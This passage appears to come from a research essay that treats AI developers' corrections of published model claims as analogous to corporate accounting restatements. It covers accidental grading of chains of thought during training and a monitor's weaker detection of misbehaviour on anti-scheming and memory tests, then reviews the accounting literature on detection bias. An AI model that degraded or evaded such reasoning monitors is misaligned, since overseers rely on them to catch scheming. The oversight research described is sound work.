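OpenAI similarly disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. OpenAI's safety conclusion stayed the same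 while the outside reviewer's became slightly less favorable, so a dataset should record whose conclusion a correction changed.

No outsider could have found these errors by testing the finished models, yet both companies published them, at some cost to their reputations.

Corrections to safety test results are harder to trace. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* on March 5, 2026, and marked the section on chain-of-thought safety as updated on April 24, without explaining there what had changed. A researcher would need an archived copy of the March version to find out whether a result moved and in which direction.

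In the updated section, OpenAI also explains a bad result without replacing it. It measured how well a monitor could detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. Staff read samples by hand and concluded that much of the drop probably came from mismatches between the monitor and the software that graded the answers. In the Memory tests, for example, the model's reasoning often used a planted hint, and the monitor flagged it. The grader did not mark the final answer as biased, so the flag counted as a false alarm. OpenAI will leave both tests out of future system cards until it has improved them.

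In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept a score of 0.868 on hateful content but added a footnote saying it had investigated and found that the score resulted from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translation. Because the original score is still published, readers can accept or reject this explanation, and researchers should code such a footnote as an annotation.

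### A working definition

These cases suggest that a restatement has to meet three conditions. First, the developer, or someone speaking for it, publicly changes or withdraws a claim it had published. Second, the change concerns the same model, test and settings as the original claim. Third, the developer concedes, explicitly or by withdrawing the claim, that the original was wrong when made. If the developer changes a figure without notice, the change is a *silent revision*, which may or may not correct an error.

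The first condition excludes drafts. OpenAI gave reporters an advance copy of the Astra announcement that listed a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page listed 99.9%. OpenAI never presented the lower figure to the public as a claim, so replacing it did not correct anything the public had relied on.

The second condition excludes changes that follow from something else:

- When the owner of a benchmark repairs it, as Epoch did with FrontierMath, every model needs a new score. The developer's old score may have been an accurate report of how its model did on the faulty version.
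- When a developer updates a model, the new score describes a different model. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 card that it tested the latest versions of its older models, so their scores may differ from those at launch. A program that compared system cards automatically would count these differences as corrections.
- When two parties use different harnesses, both scores can stand, like the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra that Constantin contrasts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives an extreme case: the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one test between its own interface and the standard one. A harness difference leads to a restatement only if the developer misdescribed the setup it had used.

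IQuest-Coder's correction is a restatement because the mistake was in how the developer ran the test. The developer re-ran the model in a repaired environment, as it might after a benchmark repair, but the official environment was already sound by then, and the developer's own images were out of date. If the official version had contained the flaw and everyone had used it, the new score would count as re-scoring.

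### Coding the cases

For each change, a researcher should record the original and revised values, the dates, who found the error, the direction of the change, the stated cause, whether the developer announced the change, and whether it altered a safety conclusion. The direction is *favorable* if the new value makes the developer's model look better. The researcher should record intent in a separate field, because a published correction rarely reveals it and accounting researchers found that mixing errors with deliberate irregularities obscures both.

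| Field | Astra's hallucination rate | IQuest-Coder's coding score | GPT-5 and the Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 4.2% | 81.4% | Solved 10 unsolved problems |
| Revised claim | 2%, then 4.2% again | 76.2% | Withdrawn |
| Dates | September 3, 2026; reversed by September 4 | Corrected by March 2026 | October 2025 |
| Who found the error | No one identified an error | Outside developer | Outside mathematician |
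| Direction | Favorable, then unfavorable | Unfavorable | Unfavorable |
| Stated cause | Noise and general fixes | Outdated test images | Existing papers taken for new solutions |
| Announced or silent | Silent | Announced | Post deleted, with apologies |
| Safety conclusion changed | No | No | No |
| Classification | Two silent revisions | Restatement | Restatement by withdrawal |

A dataset needs two entries for the Astra column, one for each change, because recording only the net change would show no revision. The snapshots show only that the first change happened between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m. If a developer changed a figure and restored it between two snapshots, they would show neither change.

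A researcher also has to decide how many entries to record for one event. Eight figures changed on the Astra page, several of them twice, while Anthropic's error in handling chains of thought affected at least three models but led to no changed scores. Counting figures would make the Astra launch look many times more important than the training error, although the training error bears more directly on safety. Researchers can avoid this by grouping entries by event and recording what kind of claim each one concerns.

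None of the three coded cases changed a safety conclusion. Scores and other capability claims attract many people who can check them, but the errors in training procedure became known only because the developers reported them. A dataset built from news coverage would therefore contain mostly capability claims and would provide little evidence of how often developers misstate safety.

### What the direction of a correction reveals

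Developers have a reason to delay a correction that lowers a model's score, or to put the new number in a later document without comment, because it brings bad publicity and doubts about the company's other figures. A correction that raises the score has almost no downside for the developer, who can publish it within hours. An unfavorable correction is therefore stronger evidence that the original claim was wrong than a favorable one, which may only replace an unlucky run with a lucky one. IQuest-Coder's developer, for example, had no other obvious reason to lower its reported score by 5.2 points.

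Developers may also look harder for errors that lower their scores than for errors that raise them. After GPT-5.4 Thinking did badly on the Anti-Scheming and Memory tests, OpenAI's staff read samples by hand. The model improved on a third group of tests, which gave it impossible tasks, and OpenAI described no similar check of that result. OpenAI's explanation of the bad results may well be right, but a company that investigates only its disappointing scores will miss errors that raised the others.

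This selection can reverse the apparent bias. Suppose developers publish 100 wrong scores, each off by 4 points. Sixty errors favor the developer and 40 are unfavorable, so the average error is +0.8 points in the developer's favor. If developers correct 80% of the unfavorable errors but only 20% of the favorable ones, the dataset will contain 32 unfavorable errors and 12 favorable. Their average is −1.8 points, and a researcher who treated it as representative of all the errors would conclude that developers understate their results.

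Outside critics skew the dataset the other way, because they mostly look for exaggeration. Suppose, with the same 100 underlying errors as in the previous example, that their pressure leads developers to correct half of the flattering errors, while only 10% of the unflattering ones are noticed. The dataset then contains 30 flattering errors and 4 unflattering ones, averaging +3.1 points.

In general, let e be the error in a claim, with a positive value flattering the developer, and let π be the probability that the developer publishes a correction if the claim is wrong. Then

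average error among corrected claims = average error among all wrong claims + Cov(π, e) / average π

The covariance Cov(π, e) is positive when flattering errors are more likely to lead to a correction and negative when they are less likely. The two averages agree only when the covariance is zero. More corrections of the same kind would make the left side more precise but no closer to the average error.

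Recording who found each error helps because developers and outsiders select errors differently. Outsiders found the errors behind both unfavorable corrections of capability claims in the table, which fits the second example. The training disclosures fit neither example well, because Anthropic and OpenAI reported unfavorable errors that no outsider could have found from the finished models. A researcher who pooled these disclosures with the IQuest-Coder correction would average over errors that had very different chances of becoming public.

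## What selection problems did accounting and auditing researchers meet?

Accounting researchers use restatements to judge companies and their auditors, but the errors that come to light are not a random sample of all errors. Factors such as the regulator's limited budget and the skill of a company's next auditor affect which errors are found.

### Why restatements became a measure of quality

Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* that a restatement reflects badly on both the company, whose original accounts contained a material misstatement, and the auditor, who approved them. This fits DeAngelo's much-cited 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting and reports it, since a restatement suggests that one of those steps failed.

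Other measures are less direct than restatements. Audit fees and the size of the audit firm measure what goes into an audit, not whether the accounts were right. Researchers also look for unusual *accruals*, the part of profit that has not yet been received or paid in cash, but this method, unlike restatements, requires a model of what the accruals would have been without manipulation.

The measure does not capture effort. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, discuss an imaginary auditor who does no work and approves accounts that happen to be correct, and whose record therefore looks as good as a careful auditor's. They argue that the real worry is that such an auditor will make mistakes in future, which a long enough record would reveal.

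### The duty to disclose

Restatements are also attractive because accounting rules require companies listed in the United States to restate earlier accounts when they discover a material error in them. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added a requirement to announce the problem on Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events between regular reports.

A company must report under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K when its board, a board committee or an authorized officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts because of an error. It must state when it reached that conclusion, which periods the error affects, what it knows about the facts, and whether it has discussed the matter with its auditor. Companies must report most events on the form within four business days, according to the SEC's guide for investors.

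The auditor can also trigger the filing by telling the company to stop investors from relying on an old audit report. The company must disclose this and ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees with the disclosure. The company then has two business days to publish the letter, so it cannot easily keep any disagreement private.

The SEC made some concessions when it adopted the rule. A restatement that only reflects a stock split does not trigger it, and companies don't have to say how they will fix the problem. If a company reached the conclusion itself, filing late is not by itself securities fraud. This protection ends when the company's next regular report is due, and it never covers false statements in the filing.

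The duty still depends on judgement, because it begins only when someone concludes that the accounts are unreliable. Chung and Cohen (2019), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that the test for non-reliance lacks clear guidelines, which has raised concerns about "stealth restatements" that companies disclose through less visible channels. Ideagen Audit Analytics' *Understanding restatement types* separates "Big R" restatements, which come with an Item 4.02 filing, from "little r" revisions, which do not. *Data Points* (2025), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, puts the rate of Big R restatements at about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024.

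A newer rule makes the smaller corrections easier to find by requiring companies to mark the cover of an annual report that corrects past accounts. The National Law Review counted 18 companies that did so in the last quarter of 2025, down from 28 a year earlier.

### Regulators choose their cases

Many researchers who study deliberate misreporting start from the SEC's enforcement releases instead of restatements. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, examined 2,190 releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one quarterly or annual report. The SEC has a limited budget and pursues cases with strong evidence, so a company in this sample very probably did misstate its accounts, but many other companies that did so are missing from the sample.

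Dechow and colleagues note that every alternative sample is skewed as well.

| Source of cases | Companies it over-represents |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement | Possibly those whose share price fell fast once the misstatement came out, since investors' losses are easier to show |
| Shareholder lawsuits | Those with large falls in share price |
| Reports of weak internal controls | Younger companies with less developed accounting systems |
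| Restatements | Those that made a mistake, which need not be intentional |

The difficulty is that researchers observe a product of two quantities:

share of companies caught = share that misstate × detection probability

The *detection probability* is the chance that an existing misstatement is found and made public. Suppose 10% of large companies and 10% of small ones misstate their accounts. If the SEC catches 20% of the large offenders and 5% of the small ones, the observed rates are 2% and 0.5%. A researcher who ignored this difference in detection would conclude that large companies misstate four times as often as small ones.

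Large companies were overrepresented in the sample that Dechow and colleagues studied. Of the 435 misstating companies with the necessary market data, 14.7% were in the largest tenth of companies by market value and 5.1% were in the smallest tenth. The researchers suggest that this is because analysts and the press watch large companies more closely and the SEC reviews them more regularly. They also had to drop 132 companies that lacked a standard identifier, and these were probably small.

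A second problem is that companies that misstated their accounts without being caught end up in the comparison group. Dechow and colleagues built a score that predicts misstatements from a company's accounts. More than half of the known offenders scored above 1.4, compared with 20% of public companies. Some of that 20% may have been undetected offenders, which would make the score look less accurate than it is. The score may also partly predict which companies the SEC pursues, and Dechow and colleagues describe their analysis as a joint test of misstating and facing enforcement.

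The researchers doubt that selection explains all their results, because the SEC also learns of cases from tips, news reports and companies' own restatements. But those sources are selective too. Reporters and analysts, for example, also pay more attention to large companies.

### Companies choose what to admit

A company that finds an error in its accounts may not disclose it. Srinivasan, Wahid and Yu (2014), in *Admitting Mistakes*, studied the reporting of such errors by comparing foreign companies listed on US exchanges with similar American ones. Both groups answer to the SEC, but the foreign companies also have habits and auditors from their home countries.

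Srinivasan and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2010 on 1,357 foreign companies from 51 countries. These companies restated their accounts in 4.7% of company-years, compared with 7.3% for the matched American companies. The rate was 4.2% for companies from countries with a weak rule of law and 5.0% for those from countries with a strong one. After adjustment for other differences between the companies, those from weak-law countries were 42% less likely to restate than those from strong-law countries.

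On their own, these figures could mean that the foreign companies kept better accounts. To test this, Srinivasan and colleagues used reports of *material weaknesses* in internal controls, serious flaws in the checks a company runs on its own accounting. Such flaws make errors more likely, so companies that have them should restate more often if they report their errors honestly. American companies and those from strong-law countries did restate more often when they had these weaknesses, but there was no significant link among companies from weak-law countries.

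Srinivasan and colleagues used only companies' original reports on internal controls to test whether these reports predicted restatements. After restating their accounts, companies often amend the reports to admit a weakness. Including the amended reports would have created a link between admitted weaknesses and restatements even if the original reports had predicted nothing.

The researchers' conclusion that weak-law companies under-report misstatements is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A company that hides accounting errors may also hide control weaknesses. They acknowledge this possibility and tried to address it with further tests. The data on internal controls also cover only 2007 to 2010, so there are few restatements by weak-law companies to analyze.

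*Regulatory cooperation, enforcement, and accounting restatements of US-listed foreign firms* (2025) later supported the same explanation. When companies' home countries joined an agreement under which national regulators help each other enforce securities law, the companies became less likely to misstate their accounts but more likely to report the misstatements they made.

These two changes push the restatement rate in opposite directions. If the share of companies that misstate falls from 10% to 8% while the share of misstatements that are reported rises from 40% to 60%, the restatement rate rises from 4% to 4.8%. The accounts would then look worse even though they had improved. Researchers can observe only the restatement rate, so the study's conclusion depends on the statistical model it used to separate the two changes.

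### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The Importance of Distinguishing Errors from Irregularities in Restatement Research*, proposed a way to sort restatements into unintentional *errors* and intentional *irregularities*. They checked whether the company's announcement used words suggesting fraud, whether regulators took enforcement action, and whether anyone investigated the misstatement.

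Share prices fell by 14% on average when companies announced irregularities and by 2% when they announced errors. Most of the irregularities led to class-action lawsuits alleging fraud, but only one of the errors did. These two checks are not fully independent, because lawyers are more likely to sue after a large fall in the share price.

*Imperfect Accounting and Reporting Bias* (Fang, Huang and Wang, 2017) reports that the method classified 73.6% of the restatements in one government database as errors and 26.4% as irregularities. With that mix, the average price reaction would be about −5%, which describes neither group well.

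Counting intentional misstatements and honest errors together also makes the causes of fraud harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 companies had 100 restatements, 26 for intentional misstatements and 74 for honest errors. If a bonus scheme doubled the intentional misstatements and left honest errors unchanged, the total would rise to 126. A researcher who counted all restatements would see a 26% increase, even though fraud had doubled.

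Restatements caused by changes in how people interpret accounting rules can far outnumber both groups. *Restatements* (2025) reports that restatements by companies in the SEC's category for mostly small filers rose by 451% in 2021, to 1,136. The rise came mainly from special purpose acquisition companies, which are shell companies that raise money to buy a private business. SEC staff had published a statement that year on how these companies should account for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The PCAOB generally leaves the resulting restatements out of its figures, so its count for 2021 differs greatly from one that includes them.

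Separating errors from irregularities does not remove the selection problem in enforcement. If nobody investigates a deliberate misstatement and the company avoids suspicious words in its announcement, the method of Hennes and colleagues classifies it as an error. A commercial database's fraud label is not conclusive either. Yust's *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* summarizes work with three co-authors that found no credible allegation of fraud behind many restatements that Audit Analytics had marked as fraudulent. Many credible fraud cases also had no restatement.

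### Good scrutiny produces restatements

A restatement shows both that someone missed an error and that someone later found it. According to the PCAOB, 29% of companies with a Big R restatement from 2005 to 2024 had changed auditors in the year before announcing it. In an average year, 11% of all companies changed auditors. Combined with the 3% restatement rate, these figures imply that roughly 8% of companies with a new auditor announced a Big R restatement, versus about 2.4% of the others.

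New auditors may be finding errors that their predecessors missed. Alternatively, troubled companies may be more likely both to misstate their accounts and to change auditors. The PCAOB's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a researcher who assigns each restatement to the auditor at the time of the announcement will blame the auditor who found the error.

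Assigning a restatement to the auditor who approved the original accounts is fairer but does not fully solve the problem. Two equally careless auditors can have different records if only one of their clients later hires a careful auditor.

Moon and colleagues show how detection can distort a study even when the researcher has tried to control for risk. One question is whether auditors who charge more, and so presumably work harder, let fewer misstatements through. This is hard to test because risky clients pay higher fees and also misstate more often. In 2013 Lobo and Zhao proposed controlling for this risk by including whether the company eventually restated its accounts for the previous year.

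Moon and colleagues explain the flaw with two imaginary companies that both began misstating their accounts in 2004. Company A discovered its error in 2006 and corrected it, while Company B did not discover its error until 2007. In 2006, Company A's auditor raised its fee to cover the extra work and risk, and the company's 2006 accounts were clean. Company B's fee stayed the same and its 2006 accounts were wrong. Both companies had misstated their 2005 accounts, so the control treats them as equally risky. Company A's discovery of its error caused both the higher fee and the clean accounts, but the comparison makes the higher fee appear to have prevented a misstatement.

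Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in 48,738 company-years from 2004 to 2017. Audit fees were about 15% higher than expected in the year a company announced a restatement. Among companies whose previous year's accounts were wrong, 96.47% of those that had not yet announced the problem also had to restate the current year, compared with 17.36% of those that had. Adding the control changed the results for three variables.

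| Variable | Link with misstatements without the control | Link with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Higher audit fees | Weakly positive | Negative |
| Weak internal controls | Positive | Negative |
| New auditor | None | Negative |

The middle row is the clearest sign that something is wrong, because it implies that companies with weak internal controls are less likely to misstate their accounts. The last row could mislead policymakers, since it seems to support forcing companies to change auditors regularly.

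To check the explanation, Moon and colleagues simulated 1,000 companies over 20 years, so that they knew the true relationship. In one version, good and bad auditors charged the same, so fees were unrelated to audit quality. When restatements triggered higher fees, the control still produced a strong negative link.

One recommendation is to control for restatements the company has already announced, because everyone involved knows about those. Another option is to study only companies that never restated the previous year's accounts, but this shows only how misstatements begin. Researchers can also repeat the analysis on unaudited quarterly reports. If the supposed effect of better auditing appears there too, differences between the companies are a more likely cause than the auditing.

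### Databases disagree

The choice of database can also change a study's conclusion. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017) describes how Karpoff and three co-authors examined four databases used in more than 150 papers. Two list restatements, one lists shareholder lawsuits and one lists SEC enforcement releases. In tests of how companies changed after misconduct came to light, only 39% of the results held up when the researchers swapped one randomly chosen database for another.

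As a benchmark, they assembled detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which US authorities had penalized a company for financial misrepresentation. The histories contain 12,905 events, or about ten per case, including press releases, lawsuits and restatements. Comparing the databases with these histories revealed several faults:

- Depending on the database, 13% to 61% of the events it was meant to cover were missing or effectively missing.
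- The first entry came, on average, between 109 and 1,008 days after the public first learned of the misconduct.
- Only 2.6% to 42.6% of the events involved fraud, judging by the regulators' charges.

Late dates matter because researchers often measure how far a share price falls when bad news arrives. If investors learned of the misconduct a year before the recorded date, much of the fall has already happened by that date and the measured reaction is too small. A comparison of the company before and after the revelation would also wrongly count that year as "before". Dechow and colleagues describe a related problem in the government's restatement database, which recorded when the press reported a restatement, not which years it corrected. The database listed Xerox under 2002, although the company was restating its accounts for 1997 to 2001.

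The benchmark contains only cases that the authorities pursued, so it can show which known cases a database omits but not how many companies escaped enforcement.

Combining sources fills some of the gaps. Yust and his co-authors merged SEC cases with shareholder lawsuits from 1998 to 2014, excluding dismissed lawsuits and SEC cases that did not allege fraud. The SEC lacks the budget to pursue every fraud, and private lawyers avoid cases that would cost more than they could recover, so each source contains cases that the other lacks. For example, a sample of SEC cases alone would exclude Lehman Brothers' use of "Repo 105" transactions.

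The combined sample casts doubt on an earlier finding, based on SEC cases, that the four largest audit firms reduce fraud among their clients. Yust reports that the SEC may instead be less likely to investigate those firms' clients. If fraud cases were missing at random, a real effect would only be harder to detect, but if more are missing for these firms' clients, the data could show an effect where none exists.

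### Honest errors can hide manipulation

Fang and colleagues argue that honest accounting errors affect how much managers manipulate their accounts, because a deliberate misstatement is harder to spot among many innocent ones. Researchers who study fraud, however, often treat honest errors as noise to remove.

In their model, a company's reported earnings are its true earnings v, plus an honest error n, plus a bias b that the manager chooses:

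reported earnings = v + n + b

The manager gains from a higher share price P but pays a cost that rises with the square of the bias:

manager's payoff = xP − (c/2)b²

Here x measures how much the manager benefits from a higher price, and c how costly manipulation is, for example because of the risk of a lawsuit. If investors raise the price by β for each extra unit of reported earnings, the manager does best by choosing

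b = xβ/c

An increase in honest error has two opposing effects on this choice. Investors trust the reported figure less, so β falls and manipulation brings a smaller reward. But manipulation becomes harder to detect, so c falls and the manager has less reason to avoid it. The table gives an example in which true earnings and the manager's incentive x each have a variance of 1. The values of c are made up, and β follows from the model.

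| Variance of honest errors | Cost of manipulation, c | Weight investors give the report, β | Bias per unit of incentive, β/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Manipulation first rises with honest error, then falls once investors pay little attention to the reports. Fang and colleagues found this pattern in data on US companies from 1996 to 2005. They compared a company's likelihood of deliberate misstatement each quarter with the share of its industry peers that had made honest errors that quarter. The turning point was well above the average error rate, so for most companies, more honest error in the industry went with more manipulation.

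Two further results support the explanation. In industries with more errors, share prices reacted less to surprises in reported earnings, and deliberate misstatements were harder to detect. The probability of detecting fraud therefore varies between industries, and this variation is connected with the fraud itself. An industry with many honest errors could have more manipulation than its exposed cases suggest.

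Any errors in classifying misstatements carry over into the data. Fang and colleagues used the method of Hennes and colleagues, which classified 1.21% of company-quarters as having deliberate misstatements and 2.75% as having honest errors. If investigators in error-prone industries mistake some manipulation for error, the rate of deliberate misstatement in those industries is too low and the rate of honest error too high. That could account for part of the downward side of the hump.

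### The case for restatements

Despite these problems, restatements compare well with the alternatives. Doxey and colleagues quote a 2014 review by DeFond and Zhang, which ranks restatements highly for capturing audit quality directly and with little measurement error. Companies have no obvious reason to admit a material error that does not exist, so restatements produce few false positives when used to identify incorrect accounts, but many more when used to identify fraud.

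Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, tested 14 common measures against specific complaints about auditors in 141 SEC enforcement cases and 153 lawsuits. The six most frequent complaints included gathering too little evidence and lacking independence from the client. In an analysis that included all the measures together, restatements predicted all six complaints, while audit fees as a share of total fees and the use of a local industry specialist each predicted five.

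This test is partly circular, because a restatement can itself prompt an investigation or a lawsuit. Rajgopal and colleagues reduced the problem by using a comparison group of companies whose managers, but not auditors, had been investigated or sued. Doxey and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Aobdia, which found that restatements were among the strongest predictors of how well auditors had done their work, as measured by confidential results of PCAOB inspections.

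Doxey and colleagues also argue that few material misstatements escape notice. One study examined 6,702 company-years in which the SEC had written to a company with questions about its filings, and found only 211 restatements (about 3%) that seemed related to the questions. PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 audits deficient between 2004 and 2021, but these led to only 233 restatements (about 5%). Doxey and colleagues find the 5% rate surprisingly low because inspectors tend to choose risky audits.

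In its letters, the SEC asks the company questions, and inspectors judge whether the auditor followed the standards rather than whether the accounts were right. Neither check audits the accounts again, so finding few problems this way is weaker evidence of accurate accounts than it first appears. Doxey and colleagues accept that some material misstatements are never found and that estimates of how many vary widely.

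They also note that material restatements have been relatively rare since 2007 and seem to be getting rarer, and they conclude that audit quality is historically high. Better auditing would produce that trend, but so would weaker detection. Yust and his co-authors found that SEC cases and shareholder lawsuits became significantly less common between 1998 and 2014, so part of the decline in restatements could reflect less scrutiny.

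## How can undetected misstatements be estimated from detected ones?

Dividing the share of companies that get caught misstating their accounts by the detection probability gives the share that misstated them:

Pr(misstated) = Pr(misstated and caught) / Pr(caught given misstated)

Researchers can count detected misstatements but not undetected ones, so they have to estimate the total. Statisticians call this *partial observability*.

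*How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) shows how little can be inferred from detected misstatements alone. About 4% of companies on the two main US stock exchanges restate their earnings each year. That could mean that every company misstates and 4% get caught, that 4% misstate and all of them get caught, or anything in between. The only limit is that the detection probability must be at least 4%, because the share of companies misstating cannot exceed 100%.

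### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In October 2001 the energy company Enron acknowledged that the SEC was investigating it. The scandal that followed destroyed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the United States. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and reporters also searched these companies for similar fraud.

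Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this burst of scrutiny to estimate the detection probability in normal times. Let A stand for Andersen's former clients and N for all other companies. The identity holds for each group:

caught rate in N = Pr(misstated in N) × Pr(caught given misstated, N)

caught rate in A = Pr(misstated in A) × Pr(caught given misstated, A)

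Dyck and colleagues assume that both groups were equally likely to have misstated their accounts before the collapse. When the top line is divided by the bottom one, the two misstatement probabilities then cancel. They also assume that the scrutiny exposed every misstatement at Andersen's former clients, which makes the last term 1. What remains is a ratio of two observable rates:

Pr(caught given misstated, N) = caught rate in N / caught rate in A

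The sample consists of companies with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted only misstatements that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred these managers, because they had decided to misstate before they could have known about it.

The comparison uses four measures of misconduct. The counts below follow from the published totals and ratios.

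| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught (of 353) | Other companies caught (of 2,404) | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |

For restatements, the rates are 14.4% and 4.9%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the top two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounting but not, for example, a secret agreement to fix prices. Pooling those two gives their best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Treating all 189 cases as independent gives the same interval, although a single fraud can appear under both measures. The overlap has little effect on the interval, since restatements alone give about 0.24 to 0.47.

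Dyck and colleagues regard 0.33 as an upper bound, because the scrutiny probably missed something. Without their two assumptions, the formula becomes

detection probability in N = ratio × share of misstatements exposed in A × (misstatement rate in A / misstatement rate in N)

If the new auditors and everyone else exposed only 70% of the misstatements at Andersen's former clients, the detection probability would be 0.33 × 0.7, or 0.23. One reason to think they missed some is that many companies were backdating stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Outsiders did not understand the practice until 2005, so a new auditor in 2002 was unlikely to look for it. About a quarter of Andersen's former clients also followed their old audit partner to a new firm, and that partner had little reason to expose past mistakes.

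The Enron scandal probably also led auditors and regulators to look harder at companies that had never used Andersen. If so, the detection rate for those companies was above normal in 2002 and 2003, which is another reason to treat 0.33 as too high for ordinary years.

The last term in the formula could instead make 0.33 too low, if Andersen's clients had misstated more often than other companies. From 1998 to 2000, 16.4% of Andersen's clients had accounts that they restated, compared with 13.7% of other companies. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but if it were real, the ratio for restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40. On the other three measures of misconduct in the table, Andersen's clients had slightly lower rates than other companies. Leaving out each industry or region in turn keeps the ratio for restatements between 0.30 and 0.40, so the result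 does not depend on any one of them.

Dyck and colleagues estimated the share of large companies that were misreporting in an average year from 1998 to 2005. They took the share that were misreporting and later caught, and divided it by the detection probability of 0.332. For restatements, the share caught was 13.46%, which gives a total of 41%, with an interval from 30% to 55%. For securities-fraud lawsuits, the share caught was 3.4%, which gives 10%. The 41% covers any misreporting more serious than a clerical error, and they caution against reading it as a rate of severe misreporting.

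This division has a weakness, because the numerator and denominator cover different periods. The 13.46% includes misstatements detected at any later date, while the 0.33 is the chance of detection within about two years. If half of all misstatements were eventually detected, the estimate would be 27% instead of 41%.

A further test gives some evidence that other companies' old misstatements had not merely taken longer to surface. If they had, those companies should have restated much more often than Andersen's former clients from 2004 to 2006. They restated only 1.12 times as often, a difference that chance could explain.

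Andersen's clients changed auditors because of what happened at Enron. Companies choose when to make ordinary changes of auditor, so those changes, which the PCAOB linked to more restatements, cannot replace this experiment.

### Two equations for one observed outcome

A *bivariate probit* needs no sudden shock. It uses differences between companies to estimate misstatement and detection together, with an equation for each:

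M* = x′γ + u, and the company misstates its accounts if M* > 0

D* = z′β + v, and a misstatement comes to light if D* > 0

Here x and z are lists of the company's characteristics, such as its size and profits, and γ and β are the weights to estimate. The errors u and v stand for everything the lists leave out. They follow normal distributions with variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ.

A researcher sees neither M* nor D*, only whether the company had a detected misstatement (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). A detected misstatement requires both scores to be above zero. For company i, the probability of that is

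pᵢ = Φ₂(xᵢ′γ, zᵢ′β; ρ)

where Φ₂ is the joint distribution function of two normal variables with correlation ρ. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product over all companies:

L = ∏ pᵢ^Yᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − Yᵢ)

The researcher chooses the γ, β and ρ that maximize L. The estimated probability that company i misstated is then Φ(xᵢ′γ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The estimated probability that such a misstatement would be detected is pᵢ divided by Φ(xᵢ′γ).

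If x and z contain the same characteristics, the researcher cannot tell which set of weights describes misstatement and which describes detection, because swapping γ and β leaves every pᵢ unchanged. The researcher therefore needs at least one variable that affects only detection or only misstatement.

Even a good variable of this kind does not determine how common misstatements are. Suppose press coverage affects only detection, and 2% of companies with little coverage are caught, compared with 4% of those with a lot. Coverage then doubles the probability of detection, but that probability could rise from 20% to 40%, with 10% of companies misstating, or from 40% to 80%, with 5% misstating. The model's estimate depends on the shape of the normal curve, which limits how detection can rise as coverage increases. If the true relationship has a different shape, the estimate can be badly wrong.

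Variables that affect whether a misstatement is detected, but not whether it occurs, are also hard to find. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, expect detection to be more likely at companies that newspapers mention often and in industries where whistleblowers can earn a share of the penalty. But both could also deter managers from misstating. The time since a company published its accounts is a better candidate, because later scrutiny cannot change whether the accounts were wrong. But misstatements may have been more common in some years.

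The main benefit of using two equations is being able to detect opposing effects that the observed rate hides. For example, cooperation between national regulators made foreign companies less likely to misstate their accounts but more likely to report the misstatements they made. Wang (2005), in *Securities Fraud*, gave this kind of masking as a reason to model fraud and its detection separately.

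Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, applied the bivariate probit to three earlier studies of restatements. The usual logistic models combine the probability that a misstatement is committed with the probability that it is detected, and they found that separating the two mattered for interpreting the results. They recommend that researchers consider the bivariate probit when using restatements to measure accounting quality.

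Hahn and colleagues are more skeptical. They tested Wang's later version of the model on simulated data, in which they knew each company's true chance of misstating. The model estimated those chances accurately from 2,000 observations generated by the model itself, but its estimates were far off when the chances depended on company characteristics through a sine wave instead of a straight line. A researcher with real data does not know whether the relationship has the form the model assumes.

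They instead stated their assumption about detection openly. They estimated the rate of detected misconduct with a flexible statistical method, divided it by a chosen detection probability, and varied that probability to see how the answer changed. Their data covered 25,889 company-years from 2004 to 2010, about 0.5% of which led to SEC enforcement releases. Assuming an average detection probability of 30%, they concluded that at most 15% of companies engage in misconduct of the kind the SEC would pursue.

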